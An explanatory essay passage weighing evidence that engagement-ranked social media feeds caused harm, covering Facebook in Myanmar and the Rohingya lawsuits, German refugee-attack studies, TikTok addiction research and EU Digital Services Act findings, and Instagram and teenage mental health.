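In March 2018 the mission's chair, Marzuki Darusman, said that social media had played a "determining role", according to TIME's *U.N. Fact Finders Say Facebook Played a 'Determining' Role in Violence*. The investigators were more cautious in their report that August, calling the role of social media "significant" and Facebook "a useful instrument for those seeking to spread hate". Opinio Juris' *'The Role of Social Media is Significant'* (2018) points out that they described this role in the context of decades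 of discrimination and hate speech by the army and others. They also criticised Facebook's response as slow and ineffective, and called for an independent examination of how far posts had led to real violence.

Facebook commissioned and funded the second inquiry, but BSR, the non-profit consultancy that carried it out, had editorial control. BSR worked on its *Human Rights Impact Assessment* (2018) from May to September 2018. It concluded that Facebook had become "a means for those seeking to spread hate and cause harm" (quoted in The Guardian's *Rohingya sue Facebook for £150bn over Myanmar genocide*) and that posts were linked to offline violence. BSR's *Our Human Rights Impact Assessment of Facebook in Myanmar* (2018) stressed the conditions around the product: a minority of users who wanted to incite violence, a public new to the internet and weak rule of law.

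News outlets treated BSR's assessment as a confession by Facebook. Opinio Juris' *Human rights impact assessment in Myanmar* (2018) disagreed and called the document "anodyne". BSR used a method based on the UN's principles for business and human rights, which is meant to identify risks and recommend remedies. The method was reasonable for deciding what Facebook should do next, but it could not measure the effects of Facebook's ranking.

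In 2022, Amnesty International concluded that Meta's algorithms had "proactively amplified" incitement against the Rohingya and that the company had "substantially contributed" to the harm they suffered. Its sources included internal documents that Frances Haugen disclosed. In one, from August 2019, a Facebook employee wrote that features such as recommendations and optimising for engagement were a significant part of why hate speech flourished on the platform.

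That is damaging evidence about the product in general, but the employee was writing two years after the attacks and about Facebook worldwide. It applies to Myanmar in 2017 only if the ranking worked there much as it did elsewhere. This is likely, and it supports Amnesty's view that the ranking contributed. But we can't tell from this evidence whether the contribution was large enough to justify the word "substantially".

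### The survivors' lawsuits

In December 2021 Rohingya refugees began legal action in the United States and Britain. The American suit, a proposed class action, sought at least $150 billion. MediaPost's *Court Urged To Reconsider Meta Liability Over Recommendations* reports that a federal judge dismissed it because it missed a two-year time limit.

On 28 April 2026 the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, upheld the dismissal on a different ground, Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act. This 1996 law prevents courts from treating an online service as the publisher of what its users write, and under the court's earlier decisions, recommending posts counts as publishing. The judges added that the survivors had not plausibly alleged that the algorithm treated anti-Rohingya posts differently from any others. That matters to the legal test, but it does not refute the argument that ranking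 by engagement promotes hatred because it applies the same formula to every post.

All three judges wrote that their court had interpreted Section 230 too broadly in earlier cases. The survivors' complaint about the English-only reporting form may have been a more promising argument, because in 2025 the same court had allowed a claim against Twitter over a faulty system for reporting posts to proceed. But the survivors' lawyers mentioned the form only once in their opening brief and not at all in their reply, so the judges treated the point as abandoned.

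The survivors had also asked the court to apply Myanmar's law, but the judges refused. The survivors' own expert could not find a case in Myanmar about a social media company.

The survivors then asked a larger panel of the court to rehear the case. *Meta Says 9th Circ. Needn't Revisit Facebook Genocide Ruling* (Curley, 2026) reports that Meta opposed the request in June. The case does not appear in the Ninth Circuit's *Status of Pending En Banc Cases* (2026), which lists the rehearings the court had agreed to by 1 November. Because the suit failed before trial, no court has heard evidence on whether Facebook's ranking contributed to the violence.

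### Why nobody can isolate the ranking's share

The army's propaganda, the weak moderation and the ranking multiplied each other's effects. The table shows the problem with invented figures for one year, in which:

total views = hateful posts × views per post × share left up

| Situation | Hateful posts | Views per post | Share left up | Total views | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| As it happened | 3,000 | 10,000 | 100% | 30 million | |
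| No army accounts | 1,000 | 10,000 | 100% | 10 million | 67% |
| Newest-first feed | 3,000 | 5,000 | 100% | 15 million | 50% |
| Reviewers remove 60% of posts before anyone sees them | 3,000 | 10,000 | 40% | 12 million | 60% |
| All three changes | 1,000 | 5,000 | 40% | 2 million | 93% |

The three reductions add up to 177%, so they cannot be shares of a single total. It would be correct to say both that half the views depended on the ranking and that two-thirds depended on the army. Even with perfect data, a researcher could estimate only how much less hatred people would have seen under a particular alternative, such as a feed that showed the newest posts first.

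To estimate the views per post under another ranking, researchers would need to know which posts Facebook showed people in Myanmar before the attacks and which others it could have shown them, but no public archive of those feeds exists. The UN mission regretted that Facebook could not provide figures for the spread of hate speech in the country. Facebook (2018) said in a later update to its statement on the BSR assessment that it had begun giving UN investigators data it preserved in 2018. Amnesty notes earlier accusations that the company had withheld evidence from international tribunals. Researchers can use records of the army's accounts to see who posted what, but without the competing posts they cannot tell how many views the ranking added.

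There was also no comparison group, because Facebook used engagement ranking throughout the country and people without accounts could hear rumours from those who had them. Comparing districts that had many users with districts that had few would not solve this, because they also differed in wealth, religion and the presence of troops.

The link between people's views and the violence is the hardest to establish. The expulsions of 1978 and the early 1990s show that the army could carry out such a campaign without Facebook, and soldiers acting on orders did not need Facebook to know whom to attack. Online hatred could still have encouraged civilians to join in, or assured the generals that the public would support them. Both effects would be hard to detect, even with complete records from Facebook.

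### Facebook outages and attacks on refugees in Germany

The closest causal evidence comes from Germany, where the economists Müller and Schwarz studied whether Facebook helped turn hostility to refugees into violence. Their data covered 3,335 attacks over two years, according to Deutscher Präventionstag's *Did Facebook fuel Anti-Refugee Attacks in Germany?* (2018). *Fanning the Flames of Hate* (2019), their paper, measured anti-refugee feeling each week by counting posts about refugees on the Facebook page of Alternative for Germany (AfD), a far-right party. It then tested whether attacks rose more in towns with heavier Facebook use in weeks with more of these posts.

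In simplified form, their model is:

attacks = town + week + β × (use × posts) + γ × (use × posts × outage)

The "town" term accounts for lasting differences between places, such as the strength of the local far right. The "week" term accounts for events that affected the whole country equally. β (beta) measures how much more closely attacks followed the posts in towns with heavier use. "Outage" is 1 when Facebook or the local internet was down and 0 otherwise, so γ (gamma) measures how that link changed during outages. If Facebook helps to cause the attacks, β should be positive and γ negative.

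The New York Times reported in 2018 that attacks were about 50% more common where Facebook use was one standard deviation above the national average. The economists who found this pattern told the newspaper that the effect accounted for about a tenth of all the attacks, or roughly 330. The one-tenth estimate is more useful for judging Facebook's overall importance, and it means other causes would account for about nine-tenths of the attacks.

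The outages are the study's main strength, since a technical fault is unlikely to coincide with a local change in feelings about refugees. Its measure of Facebook use is weaker. Facebook does not publish usage figures for each town, so the economists counted local followers of the AfD's page and, to estimate general use, local followers of the page for Nutella, the chocolate spread. They could count only people who made their location public, who may not be typical. An internet outage also cuts off other websites and messaging services, so any fall in attacks may not be due to the loss of Facebook. In 2019 the economists wrote that outages "fully undo" the link between social media and hate crime, but they dropped that phrase from their summary in Müller and Schwarz (2020).

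The German result makes it more plausible that Facebook contributed to mob violence in Myanmar, such as the Mandalay riot. It is weaker evidence about the violence of 2017, when the army did much of the killing. It also doesn't isolate the effect of Facebook's ranking, because an outage removes the whole service, including groups and private messages. A feed that put the newest posts first would still have shown the AfD's posts to its followers.

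From 2018 a German law known as NetzDG threatened large platforms with heavy fines if they did not remove illegal posts promptly. *The Effect of Content Moderation on Online and Offline Hate* (Jiménez Durán, Müller and Schwarz, 2022) found that the law reduced crimes against refugees in towns with more far-right Facebook users. German courts and police could enforce that law, but in Myanmar the state was itself spreading the hatred, so similar pressure to moderate would have had to come from abroad or from within Facebook.

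## TikTok's feed and use that people say they do not want

TikTok may leave its own users worse off, whereas the violence in Myanmar harmed people who may never have opened Facebook. TikTok's users open the app by choice, but often say afterwards that they wish they had spent less time on it. If they mean it, the time people spend on a product is poor evidence that it does them good.

### How the feed learns and why it rarely stops

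TikTok's For You feed shows one full-screen video at a time, which makes viewing time an unusually clean signal. When three posts are visible on a Facebook page, the company has to guess which one the user is reading, whereas a swipe on TikTok can refer to only one video. The signals also arrive quickly. Narayanan estimates that someone who uses TikTok for an hour a day sees half a million videos in four years, which works out at about one every ten or eleven seconds. The system can learn from these signals even if the user never likes, follows or comments on anything.

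On TikTok, as on YouTube, viewing time does not show why someone kept watching, so a dieting video that makes a person anxious can count the same as one they enjoy.

Other features remove points where a person might stop watching. Infinite scroll loads more videos before the user reaches the end of the list, and autoplay starts each video without a button press. Push notifications also give people who have closed the app a reason to reopen it.

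The European Commission (2026), in *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's addictive design in breach*, argues that this constant supply of new content puts the brain into "autopilot mode" and may lead to compulsive use. That is plausible, but the Commission's full announcement of similar findings against Meta does not estimate how much extra use any one feature causes. The companies could measure this with an ordinary A/B test that switched autoplay off for some users. The test would need to run for months because early effects may not last. Facebook's extra notifications, for example, raised engagement only at first.

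### An impulsive side and a reflective side

*The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) models a user whose impulses and considered wishes conflict. The user's reflective side weighs watching against other uses of the time, but the impulsive side carries on if the content is compelling enough. The company in the model wants to make its users happy but sees only how much they watch. Unwanted use can therefore arise even if the company isn't greedy, although a greedy one would have less reason to fix it.

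A simplified version with invented numbers shows what can go wrong. Each video lasts a minute. A good video is worth 3 points to the user, the rest are worth nothing, and a minute spent on something else is worth 1 point. The feed shows the good videos first. When they run out, the reflective side wants to stop, but after each video there is a chance p that the impulsive side takes over and the user watches one more. On average:

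extra videos = p / (1 − p)

| Feed | Good videos | p | Extra videos | Total minutes | Value minus cost of time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 10 | 80% | 4 | 14 | 30 − 14 = 16 |
| More good videos | 20 | 80% | 4 | 24 | 60 − 24 = 36 |
| More compelling extra videos | 10 | 96% | 24 | 34 | 30 − 34 = −4 |

Both changes to the original feed increase viewing. The first more than doubles the user's benefit, but the second leaves the user worse off than if they had never opened the app. A company that compares only viewing time will choose the second. It would make the same mistake if autoplay or infinite scroll raised p from 80% to 96% with the same videos.

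The fact that people keep TikTok does not prove that they gain from it overall. They may misjudge how long they will stay on it, or they may lose something by leaving alone that they would not lose if others left too. Economists have found evidence of both.

### What "addiction" does and does not mean

Economists call a product addictive if using it now makes people use it more later (habit formation) and if people use it more than they had planned to (a self-control problem). *Digital addiction* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2026) applies this definition to social media. Psychiatrists have a stricter definition. The DSM-5, the main American psychiatric manual, classifies gambling disorder as a behavioural addiction but has no entry for social media addiction, which researchers still disagree about how to define.

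Lists of symptoms can make addiction look nearly universal. Allcott and his co-authors surveyed about 2,000 American adults and found that 84% often or always had at least one sign of addiction on their lists, and 41% had at least one of the more severe signs. But the milder signs include checking one's phone immediately on waking, which more than 70% of people did, perhaps only because they use it as an alarm clock. People's own judgements of their phone use were more divided. About 40% wanted to cut it by more than a fifth, about 42% did not want to change it, and 19% thought their phone made their life worse.

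### Paying people to use their phones less

In a 2020 experiment, the same adults installed an Android app that recorded their use of Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers. The researchers then tested each half of the economic definition separately.

In a test of habit formation, a randomly chosen group received $2.50 for every hour they cut from their app use over three weeks. Their use fell by 56 minutes a day, or 39%. Six weeks after the payments stopped, they still used the apps 12 minutes a day less than the comparison group. Without habit formation, their use should have returned to normal once the payments ended.

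To test for self-control problems, the researchers gave some people a tool for setting daily limits on each app, which took effect the next day. 89% used it without being paid to, and their app use fell by 22 minutes a day, or 16%, over 12 weeks. On average, people would have paid $4.20 to keep the tool for three more weeks. They probably wouldn't pay for a tool that restricts them unless they expected to break their own plans.

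Allcott and colleagues used a model to estimate what share of social media use comes from problems with self-control. They fitted it to the results from both the payments and the limits. The payments show how strongly people respond when an hour of scrolling costs them money, and how much of that response lasts. The limits show how far people's plans for the next day differ from what they then do. When they removed the self-control problem from the model, predicted use fell by 31%, or 48 minutes a day.

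That is almost double the 16% fall that the limits produced, so about half of the estimate comes from the model. Some gap is to be expected, because people who underestimate temptation will set their limits too loosely. The original paper, *Digital Addiction* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2021), found that people were partly unaware of their self-control problems and paid little attention to habit formation. This also weakens the argument that people made worse off by the app would delete it.

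Self-control problems added less than 10 minutes of use a day for 22% of participants and more than 100 minutes for 13%. The products may still do more good than harm. The researchers estimated that overuse costs American users about $20 billion a year in total, while estimates of the value that a single platform provides run from $50 billion to more than $300 billion. Paying people to cut down raised an overall measure of wellbeing by a modest 0.09 standard deviations, mainly because they could concentrate better. Happiness, depression and anxiety did not change significantly.

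The experiment did not include TikTok, and short videos have become far more popular since 2020. The participants were volunteers with an average age of 34, although results for those under 30 were similar. Reweighting the sample to resemble the country's population increased the estimate. The researchers also guided people through choosing their limits, and they think the tool alone would have had a smaller effect.

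The 31% figure is hard to use for judging a design, mainly because it does not separate the effects of design from other causes. In the same survey, people also reported overdoing unhealthy food and television. Some of the 48 minutes a day may come from infinite scroll or ranking by engagement, and some would probably remain with any entertaining app on a phone. To separate these causes, researchers would need to repeat the experiment with versions of an app with and without those features.

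### Collective traps

Even people with perfect self-control may use an app they wish did not exist. A collective trap is a product people use because others do, although many would prefer that nobody used it. Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2024) tested for such traps in *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, which studied more than 1,000 American college students in the summer of 2023.

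The researchers first asked students who used TikTok or Instagram how much they would need to be paid to deactivate their account for four weeks while everyone else kept using theirs. They then asked for the same figure assuming that the other participating students at the same university had also been asked to deactivate for money. Finally, they asked about deactivating all participating students' accounts, including the respondent's own, and let students either ask for a payment or give up money to make it happen. The answers could have real consequences because the researchers promised to carry out the mass deactivation at any university where two-thirds of students signed up. The students thought this had about a 45% chance of happening for Instagram.

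| Average for active users | TikTok | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| Quit alone | Would need $55 | Would need $47 |
| Quit when other participants have been asked to quit | Would need $39 | Would need $37 |
| Everyone taking part quits, including the respondent | Would pay $24 | Would pay $6 |
| Share of users who would pay for everyone to quit | 60% | 46% |

The usual way to measure a product's value is to ask what people would need to give it up. By that measure a month of TikTok is worth $55 to the average user. But the question compares using TikTok with being the only one who doesn't, and being left out may be worse than living in a world without TikTok. In the notation of Bursztyn and his co-authors, slightly simplified:

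value of the product to a user = payment needed to quit alone + value of being a non-user while others use it

The average student values TikTok's existence at −$24 but would need to be paid $55 to quit alone. Being the only non-user is therefore worth −$79 to the student, and the corresponding figure for Instagram is −$53. On these figures, using TikTok leaves the student worse off, but being without it while everyone else has it is much worse, so the student stays. The $55 correctly measures what one person loses by leaving, but it is misleading as a measure of whether students gain from TikTok.

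The second row of the table is harder to explain. Students still wanted $39 to quit TikTok once the others had gone, though they should have accepted very little if they used it only to keep up with one another. Taken literally, the averages suggest that a student would be happiest staying on after the others leave. The researchers say this fits other evidence that people enjoy having what others lack. Alternatively, the students who offered to pay for a mass deactivation may have been partly expressing disapproval of social media.

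To check for this, the researchers repeated the experiment with map and navigation apps. Students valued these apps less when asked about everyone losing them, but still valued them highly. That rules out a general dislike of phones or technology companies as the explanation. It is a weaker test for disapproval of social media in particular, because few people disapprove of maps. When asked why they still used the platform, users who preferred a world without it most often cited fear of missing out.

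The sample was also self-selected. Only 57% of those who began the TikTok survey and 46% of those who began the Instagram one agreed to take part in the deactivation study, and people willing to quit for a month may like the apps less than others do. Handel, Jiménez-Durán and Roth (2026) have since presented the results to American policymakers as strong evidence of a trap. That is fair for students like these, but the evidence is weaker for users in general, which is a good reason to repeat the experiment.

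This kind of trap needs a different remedy from a self-control problem. A time limit helps someone who wants to scroll less, but it does nothing for someone who scrolls because their friends do. The trap does not depend on how the feed is ranked, since an app that showed the newest videos first could trap people in the same way if enough of their friends used it. But companies can make it worse, because anything that makes non-users feel more excluded also raises demand. Bursztyn and his co-authors give the example of Apple's messaging app, which shows texts from Android phones in green bubbles instead of blue.

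### The legal test in Europe

The Digital Services Act (DSA), the European Union's main law on online platforms, places extra duties on services with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU. Isola (2026), in *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?*, explains two relevant duties. Article 34 requires a company to assess the risks its service creates, including how its recommendations contribute to them. Article 35 requires it to reduce those risks through reasonable, proportionate and effective measures.

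The Commission can therefore establish a breach by showing that TikTok failed to examine a serious risk properly, or took measures that did not work. It does not have to prove that TikTok made European teenagers more depressed, a population-level effect that would require a comparison between similar societies with and without TikTok. Companies also have less incentive to avoid studying their products' effects, because failing to study them is itself a breach of Article 34.

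In 2026 the Commission used this method against the design of both TikTok and Meta's platforms.

| Preliminary findings | Design at issue | What the company allegedly failed to assess | Changes the Commission suggested |
|---|---|---|---|
| TikTok, 6 February | Infinite scroll, autoplay, notifications, personalised recommendations | Signs of compulsive use, such as minors' use at night and how often people open the app | Disable infinite scroll over time, add effective screen breaks, adapt the recommendations |
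| Facebook and Instagram, 10 July | The same four features | Minors' use at night, and whether optimising formats such as reels leads to excessive use | Turn off autoplay and infinite scroll by default, add effective breaks, make recommendations less engagement-oriented |
| TikTok, 6 November | The For You recommendations | How the algorithm may lead users into rabbit holes | Rely more on stated preferences, stop using viewing time, improve user controls, test the algorithm regularly |

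Both companies already offered time-management tools and parental controls. In *Commission preliminarily finds the addictive design of Instagram and Facebook in breach* (European Commission, 2026), the Commission objects that users can easily dismiss the time-management tools and that the parental controls work only for parents with enough time and technical skill. The American experiment on phone limits gives some support to the first objection. Its limits reduced use, but people usually could not override them on the spot, whereas they can dismiss a reminder on impulse with a tap.

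Not all lawyers accept the reasoning. Verfassungsblog's *Press-Release Governance* (2026) calls the legal basis of the Meta findings "contestable" and argues that the findings make more sense as strategy and symbolism. The Commission has published its conclusions and described its sources, which include internal company documents and interviews with experts on behavioural addiction, but outsiders cannot yet check how well the documents support the conclusions.

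### The rabbit-hole findings against TikTok

The November case deals most directly with how TikTok ranks videos. In *EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful 'rabbit holes'*, Martin (2026) reports that Commission officials described it as EU regulators' first direct challenge to a major platform's engagement-based recommendations. The Commission deliberately studied videos that broke neither the law nor TikTok's rules, such as "what I eat in a day" clips. It argues that one such video is harmless to most people, but several hundred in a row may not be.

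A feed can fill with one subject even if the videos aren't extreme and the user doesn't want more of them. Suppose 2% of a user's feed is about sadness, the user watches those videos three times as long as others, and the system sets each subject's share of the feed to its share of the previous day's viewing time. Sad videos rise to 6% of the feed on the second day, 16% on the third, 36% on the fourth and 62% on the fifth. If the user taps "not interested" on the fourth day and the system halves the weight on sad videos once, they still make up 45% of the feed on the fifth. These figures are invented, and real systems mix in other subjects to slow such a spiral. But the example matches one of the Commission's complaints, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *TikTok For You Feed Breaches DSA, EU Finds* (2026), that the algorithm gives more weight to viewing time than to a user's request to see less of something.

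In its risk report for 2025, TikTok called this danger "Concentrated Content". Isola notes that the company accepted that repeated viewing might harm wellbeing even when every video was within the rules. Its main remedy is "dispersion", which avoids recommending similar videos on sensitive themes one after another. TikTok rated the risk that remained after its safeguards as medium, partly based on the number of rule-breaking videos it had removed. Isola points out that this number does not measure whether dispersion works, because dispersion applies to videos that TikTok allows. The report omits the relevant figure, which is how often users still receive a fifth or tenth video on the same theme.

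The Commission says it has tested dispersion and found it ineffective. It analysed about 20,000 videos with help from psychologists and psychiatrists, and found that refreshing the feed helped only briefly. Officials are keeping the test methods secret so that platforms cannot game them, which is sensible for a regulator but prevents other researchers from checking the result. Amnesty International's studies, summarised in *Can EU Action Against TikTok Rabbit Holes Lead to Real Social Media Design Change?* (Dittmer, 2026), also found that the feed could draw children who engaged with mental-health videos towards depressive and suicidal ones. The studies do not establish how many children this happens to.

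Although the Commission alleges a breach, it says only that repeated exposure "may have serious negative effects", including anxiety, lower self-esteem and worsening of existing eating disorders (quoted in *EU charges TikTok over leading users into harmful 'rabbit holes'*, Cunningham, 2026). The legal test requires no more than that, so a final decision against TikTok would not establish how much anxiety or illness the feed had caused.

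TikTok may hold better evidence. Martin describes an internal review, first reported by Bloomberg, of the suicide of 16-year-old Chase Nasca in February 2022. The app had shown him one video after another about sadness and suicide. The review found that he belonged to a control group of about 10% of users from whom TikTok was withholding changes meant to prevent repeated exposure to harmful subjects. Nobody can know whether those changes would have saved him, but the case shows that TikTok had identified the risk by then and had a remedy it thought worth testing. With a control group that large, TikTok could also measure how much the remedy reduced exposure and, if it had surveyed users, whether they felt any better. It is uncomfortable to want this evidence because TikTok could gather it only by leaving some users without the protection.

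The Commission wants TikTok to depend more on what users explicitly say they want, but very few people use the controls that platforms offer. If TikTok stopped using viewing time and most users stated no preferences, it would have to rely on likes and shares, which are also forms of engagement. TikTok could avoid this by putting enough short survey questions in people's feeds to predict how users would answer them, and ranking videos by those predictions.

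TikTok rejects both sets of findings about its design. In February it called the Commission's findings at the time a "categorically false and entirely meritless depiction" of its platform (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk*). In November it called the Commission's statements "fundamentally inaccurate" and said it gave users direct control over what they saw. The case was still at the preliminary stage in mid-November 2026. TikTok can inspect the Commission's file and reply in writing, and a final decision could bring a fine of up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover. Stanciuc (2026) puts the same ceiling for Meta at about $12 billion in *EU: Meta's autoplay and infinite scroll breach the DSA*.

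The Commission is separately investigating rabbit holes on Facebook and Instagram. It has also proposed the KIDS Act, which would forbid platforms from recommending content to children based on engagement signals alone. Officials told journalists that the TikTok investigation directly inspired that rule.

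## Instagram and teenagers' mental health

European regulators can act against TikTok and Meta without proving that their apps have made teenagers ill, but many parents and politicians believe the apps have done so. The share of Americans aged 12 to 17 who had a major depressive episode in the previous year rose from 8.2% in 2011 to 15.7% in 2019, according to the government's National Survey on Drug Use and Health. The rise was steeper among girls. Over the same period, smartphones became common and Instagram, launched in 2010, became part of daily life for many teenagers. Some researchers think social media caused much of the increase in distress, while others think it contributed little.

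Meta points out that the rate of teenage depression has since fallen, from 20.8% in 2021 to 15.4% in 2024, while teenagers' use of social media rose or held steady. This counts against the theory that more use always means more depression. It is weaker evidence that social media is harmless, because the pandemic probably raised the 2021 figure, and the 2024 rate is still nearly twice that of 2011. The survey also changed its methods during the pandemic, so comparisons between rates before and after 2020 are rough.

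### Four ways Instagram might cause harm

Teenagers may compare themselves with flattering photos of classmates and celebrities and feel worse about their own looks or lives. They may lose sleep by using their phones at night. Time on Instagram may replace time with friends, exercise or homework. Classmates or strangers may use it to harass them. The table separates the effects almost any photo-sharing app would have from those engagement optimisation may add.

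| Route | From the medium itself | What engagement optimisation may add |
|---|---|---|
| Social comparison | People post flattering photos of themselves, and others can count the likes | A ranking that favours the most eye-catching photos, including those of strangers |
| Lost sleep | A phone in the bedroom and friends who are still awake | Autoplay, endless feeds and late notifications |
| Displaced time | Any absorbing pastime takes time from others | Longer sessions and more frequent visits |
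| Harassment | Private messages, group chats and fake accounts | Suggestions that put strangers in touch with teenagers, and extra reach for posts that start fights |

Harassment probably depends least on engagement optimisation, because a bully can use a group chat that has no ranking. The loss of time for other activities depends on it most, because the company is trying to make visits longer and more frequent. It is less clear how much social comparison depends on it. If Instagram showed the newest posts first, a girl would still see her classmates' holiday photos, but she would probably see fewer fitness models she does not follow.

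A narrower danger is that ranking can fill a teenager's feed with videos about dieting or self-harm. Lim, Cheng and Lim (2026), in *Adolescent Mental Health in the Age of Social Media*, reviewed the clinical evidence and rejected "a simple screen-time model". They link the risk more closely to a teenager's vulnerability and to harmful or algorithmically amplified content. If they are right, many of the large surveys measure exposure poorly, because they record little besides hours of use.

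### Haidt and Odgers

Jonathan Haidt, a social psychologist at New York University, makes the case against social media in *The Anxious Generation* (2024). Teenage depression rose at about the same time in several rich countries, and it rose most among girls, who use visual platforms such as Instagram more than boys do. Haidt argues that other explanations fit this pattern badly. The American economy, for example, was recovering from the 2008 financial crisis while teenagers' mental health was getting worse.

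Haidt's best argument is that Instagram can harm a whole group, including those who don't use it. Once most of a class socialises by phone, a girl who stays off Instagram still loses the afternoons her classmates used to spend together. She may be as lonely as the users, or lonelier. A comparison of users with non-users would then find little difference, even if the arrival of Instagram had harmed both.

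Candice Odgers, a psychologist at the University of California, Irvine, reviewed the book for *Nature* in *The great rewiring* (2024). She argues that two trends rising together prove little, and that hundreds of researchers have looked for large effects and found small, mixed or no associations. Where studies do find a link, it may be because teenagers who are already struggling turn to social media more. She also worries that wrongly blaming social media would draw attention away from other causes of distress.

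If the group argument is right, wellbeing should fall where social media spreads. Odgers cites *Estimating the association between Facebook adoption and well-being in 72 countries* (2023), in which Matti Vuorre and Andrew Przybylski compared the growth of Facebook with survey answers from nearly a million people and found no such pattern. This is a useful test because it compares whole countries over time. But the surveys covered people aged 15 and over, so they would not have shown a sharp decline among 14-year-old girls.

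Studies of individuals cannot settle the dispute about Instagram, because the two sides disagree about whether the harm to a whole peer group is much larger than the harm to one member. Haidt's account depends on a large group effect. Like the appeal to interference in the feed experiments, this argument needs independent evidence, ideally from places where whole groups gained or lost access together.

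### Correlations between use and distress

*The association between adolescent well-being and digital technology use* (Amy Orben and Andrew Przybylski, 2019) analysed surveys of 355,358 teenagers in Britain and the United States. Researchers can analyse such data in thousands of defensible ways, for example by choosing different questions to represent wellbeing, and can find almost any result if they pick only one. Orben and Przybylski therefore ran a very large number of analyses and looked at all the results. Teenagers who used more digital technology had slightly lower wellbeing, but technology use explained at most 0.4% of the variation in wellbeing.

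That is equivalent to a correlation of about −0.06, where 0 means no relationship and −1 a perfect negative one. In the same data, eating potatoes regularly had a link to wellbeing of similar size, and wearing glasses had a stronger one. These comparisons give a good sense of scale but do not rule out a real effect, because a teenager's wellbeing has so many causes that few of them explain much of it alone.

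Haidt objects that Orben and Przybylski combined social media with television and other technology, and boys with girls. He estimates that the correlation between social media use and poor mental health among girls is between 0.15 and 0.20. If it is 0.20, a girl whose social media use is one standard deviation above average would typically score 0.2 standard deviations worse on mental health than the average girl. Social media use would account for only 4% of the variance in girls' mental health.

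A correlation of either size could arise because unhappy teenagers spend more time online. Nagata, Otmar and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Social Media Use and Depressive Symptoms During Early Adolescence* by following nearly 12,000 American children from the age of nine or ten. When children used social media more than their own average, they tended to have more depressive symptoms a year later, but more symptoms did not predict more use. This is evidence that Odgers's explanation is incomplete, at least for this age group. However, something else, such as falling out with friends, could lead first to more time online and then to depression.

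*Planned Social Media Ban and Depression and Anxiety in Adolescents* (Bilston, Brown and colleagues, 2026) notes that reviews of earlier reviews have found only small associations between social media use and teenagers' mental health. These averages may hide differences by age. *Delaying children’s first use of social media may protect mental health* (Gilbert, 2026) describes Australian research suggesting that parents, schools and the age at which children start may matter as much as restricting access. However, parents who make their children wait probably differ in other ways, such as how closely they supervise them, so the later start itself may not be what protects the child.

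### Facebook's arrival at American colleges

The best evidence on whole groups comes from Facebook's early years, when the site opened to one American college after another. In *Social Media and Mental Health* (2022), Luca Braghieri, Ro'ee Levy and Alexey Makarin used the difference-in-differences method to compare changes in students' mental health at colleges that had just gained access with changes at colleges still waiting. Across 775 colleges, they found that Facebook's arrival worsened an index of mental health by 0.085 standard deviations, which they estimate is about a fifth of the effect of losing a job.

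"Social Media and Mental Health" attributes Facebook's negative effect on college students' mental health mainly to unfavourable comparisons with other students. This effect is hard to blame on engagement optimisation, because Facebook reached the colleges studied in 2004 and 2005, before it had a News Feed and years before it ranked posts by engagement. Being able to look through each other's profiles seems to have been enough to make some students feel worse.

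The study does not show that later changes were harmless. Facebook in 2004 was a website that students opened on a computer, and today's Instagram takes up far more of many teenagers' time. Most of the students were adults, so the effect on 13-year-olds could be larger or smaller.

### Paying people to leave

A deactivation experiment pays randomly chosen users to stop using a platform and compares them with users who keep using it. In *The Welfare Effects of Social Media*, Allcott, Braghieri and colleagues (2019) paid American adults to leave Facebook for the four weeks before the 2018 midterm elections. Leaving freed about an hour a day and raised wellbeing by about 0.09 standard deviations. People who left also knew less about current news and used Facebook less after the experiment ended.

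Academics and Meta ran two much larger experiments together during the 2020 election, one on Facebook and one on Instagram. Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues (2025), in *The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users' Emotional State*, asked some people to leave for six weeks and a comparison group to leave for only the first week. An index of happiness, depression and anxiety improved by 0.060 SD for people who left Facebook and by 0.041 SD for people who left Instagram. If a week's break has lasting benefits, these figures are slightly too low, because the comparison group had a break too.

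The Instagram effect came mainly from women under 25, and the Facebook effect from people over 35. The Instagram result fits the concern about girls. However, these comparisons were exploratory, and dividing a sample by age and sex will often produce a larger effect in one group by chance. The participants were adults, so the experiment did not test the effect on 14-year-old girls.

Results from smaller studies vary more. *Social Media Detox and Youth Mental Health* (Calvert, Cipriani and colleagues, 2025) followed 295 Americans aged 18 to 24 through a week's break from social media. Their symptoms of depression fell by about 25%, but they had chosen to take the break, and the study had no comparison group. *The effects of social media abstinence on affective well-being and life satisfaction* (Lemahieu, Vander Zwalmen and colleagues, 2025) pooled ten studies covering about 4,700 people and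 found no significant effect on mood or life satisfaction. The large experiments are more reliable than either, and they suggest a small benefit.

### Instagram's leaked surveys

In September 2021 the Wall Street Journal published research by Instagram's staff from documents that Frances Haugen had disclosed. In one survey, 32% of teenage girls who felt bad about their bodies said Instagram made them feel worse. A slide from 2019 summarised an earlier finding as "We make body image issues worse for one in three teen girls".

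That summary leaves out the words "who felt bad about their bodies". If, hypothetically, 40% of girls had felt this way, 32% of them would be about 13% of all girls. That is still a very large number of people for a product used worldwide.

Meta replied that the Journal had ignored more favourable answers. The survey asked about twelve problems, including loneliness, anxiety and sadness. Meta said that on all of them except body image, teenage girls who were struggling were more likely to say that Instagram helped than that it made things worse. The company also pointed out that some of the research involved only a few dozen teenagers.

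Survey answers like these are weak evidence of cause, whichever side uses them. A girl can report that she felt bad after looking at Instagram, but she cannot know how she would have felt that year without it. The surveys are much better evidence of what the company knew. By 2020 its researchers had told colleagues that many girls blamed Instagram for making them feel worse about their bodies, so Meta cannot claim that the harm was unforeseen, although it can still say that it is unproven.

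Instagram had also tested one suspected cause of distress by hiding the number of likes on posts. According to a slide that staff showed Mark Zuckerberg in 2020, this did not change overall measures of wellbeing. The test is valuable because it isolated a single feature, which is impossible in experiments where people quit a platform. The result suggests that visible like counts are not a large cause of distress on average.

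### Project Mercury

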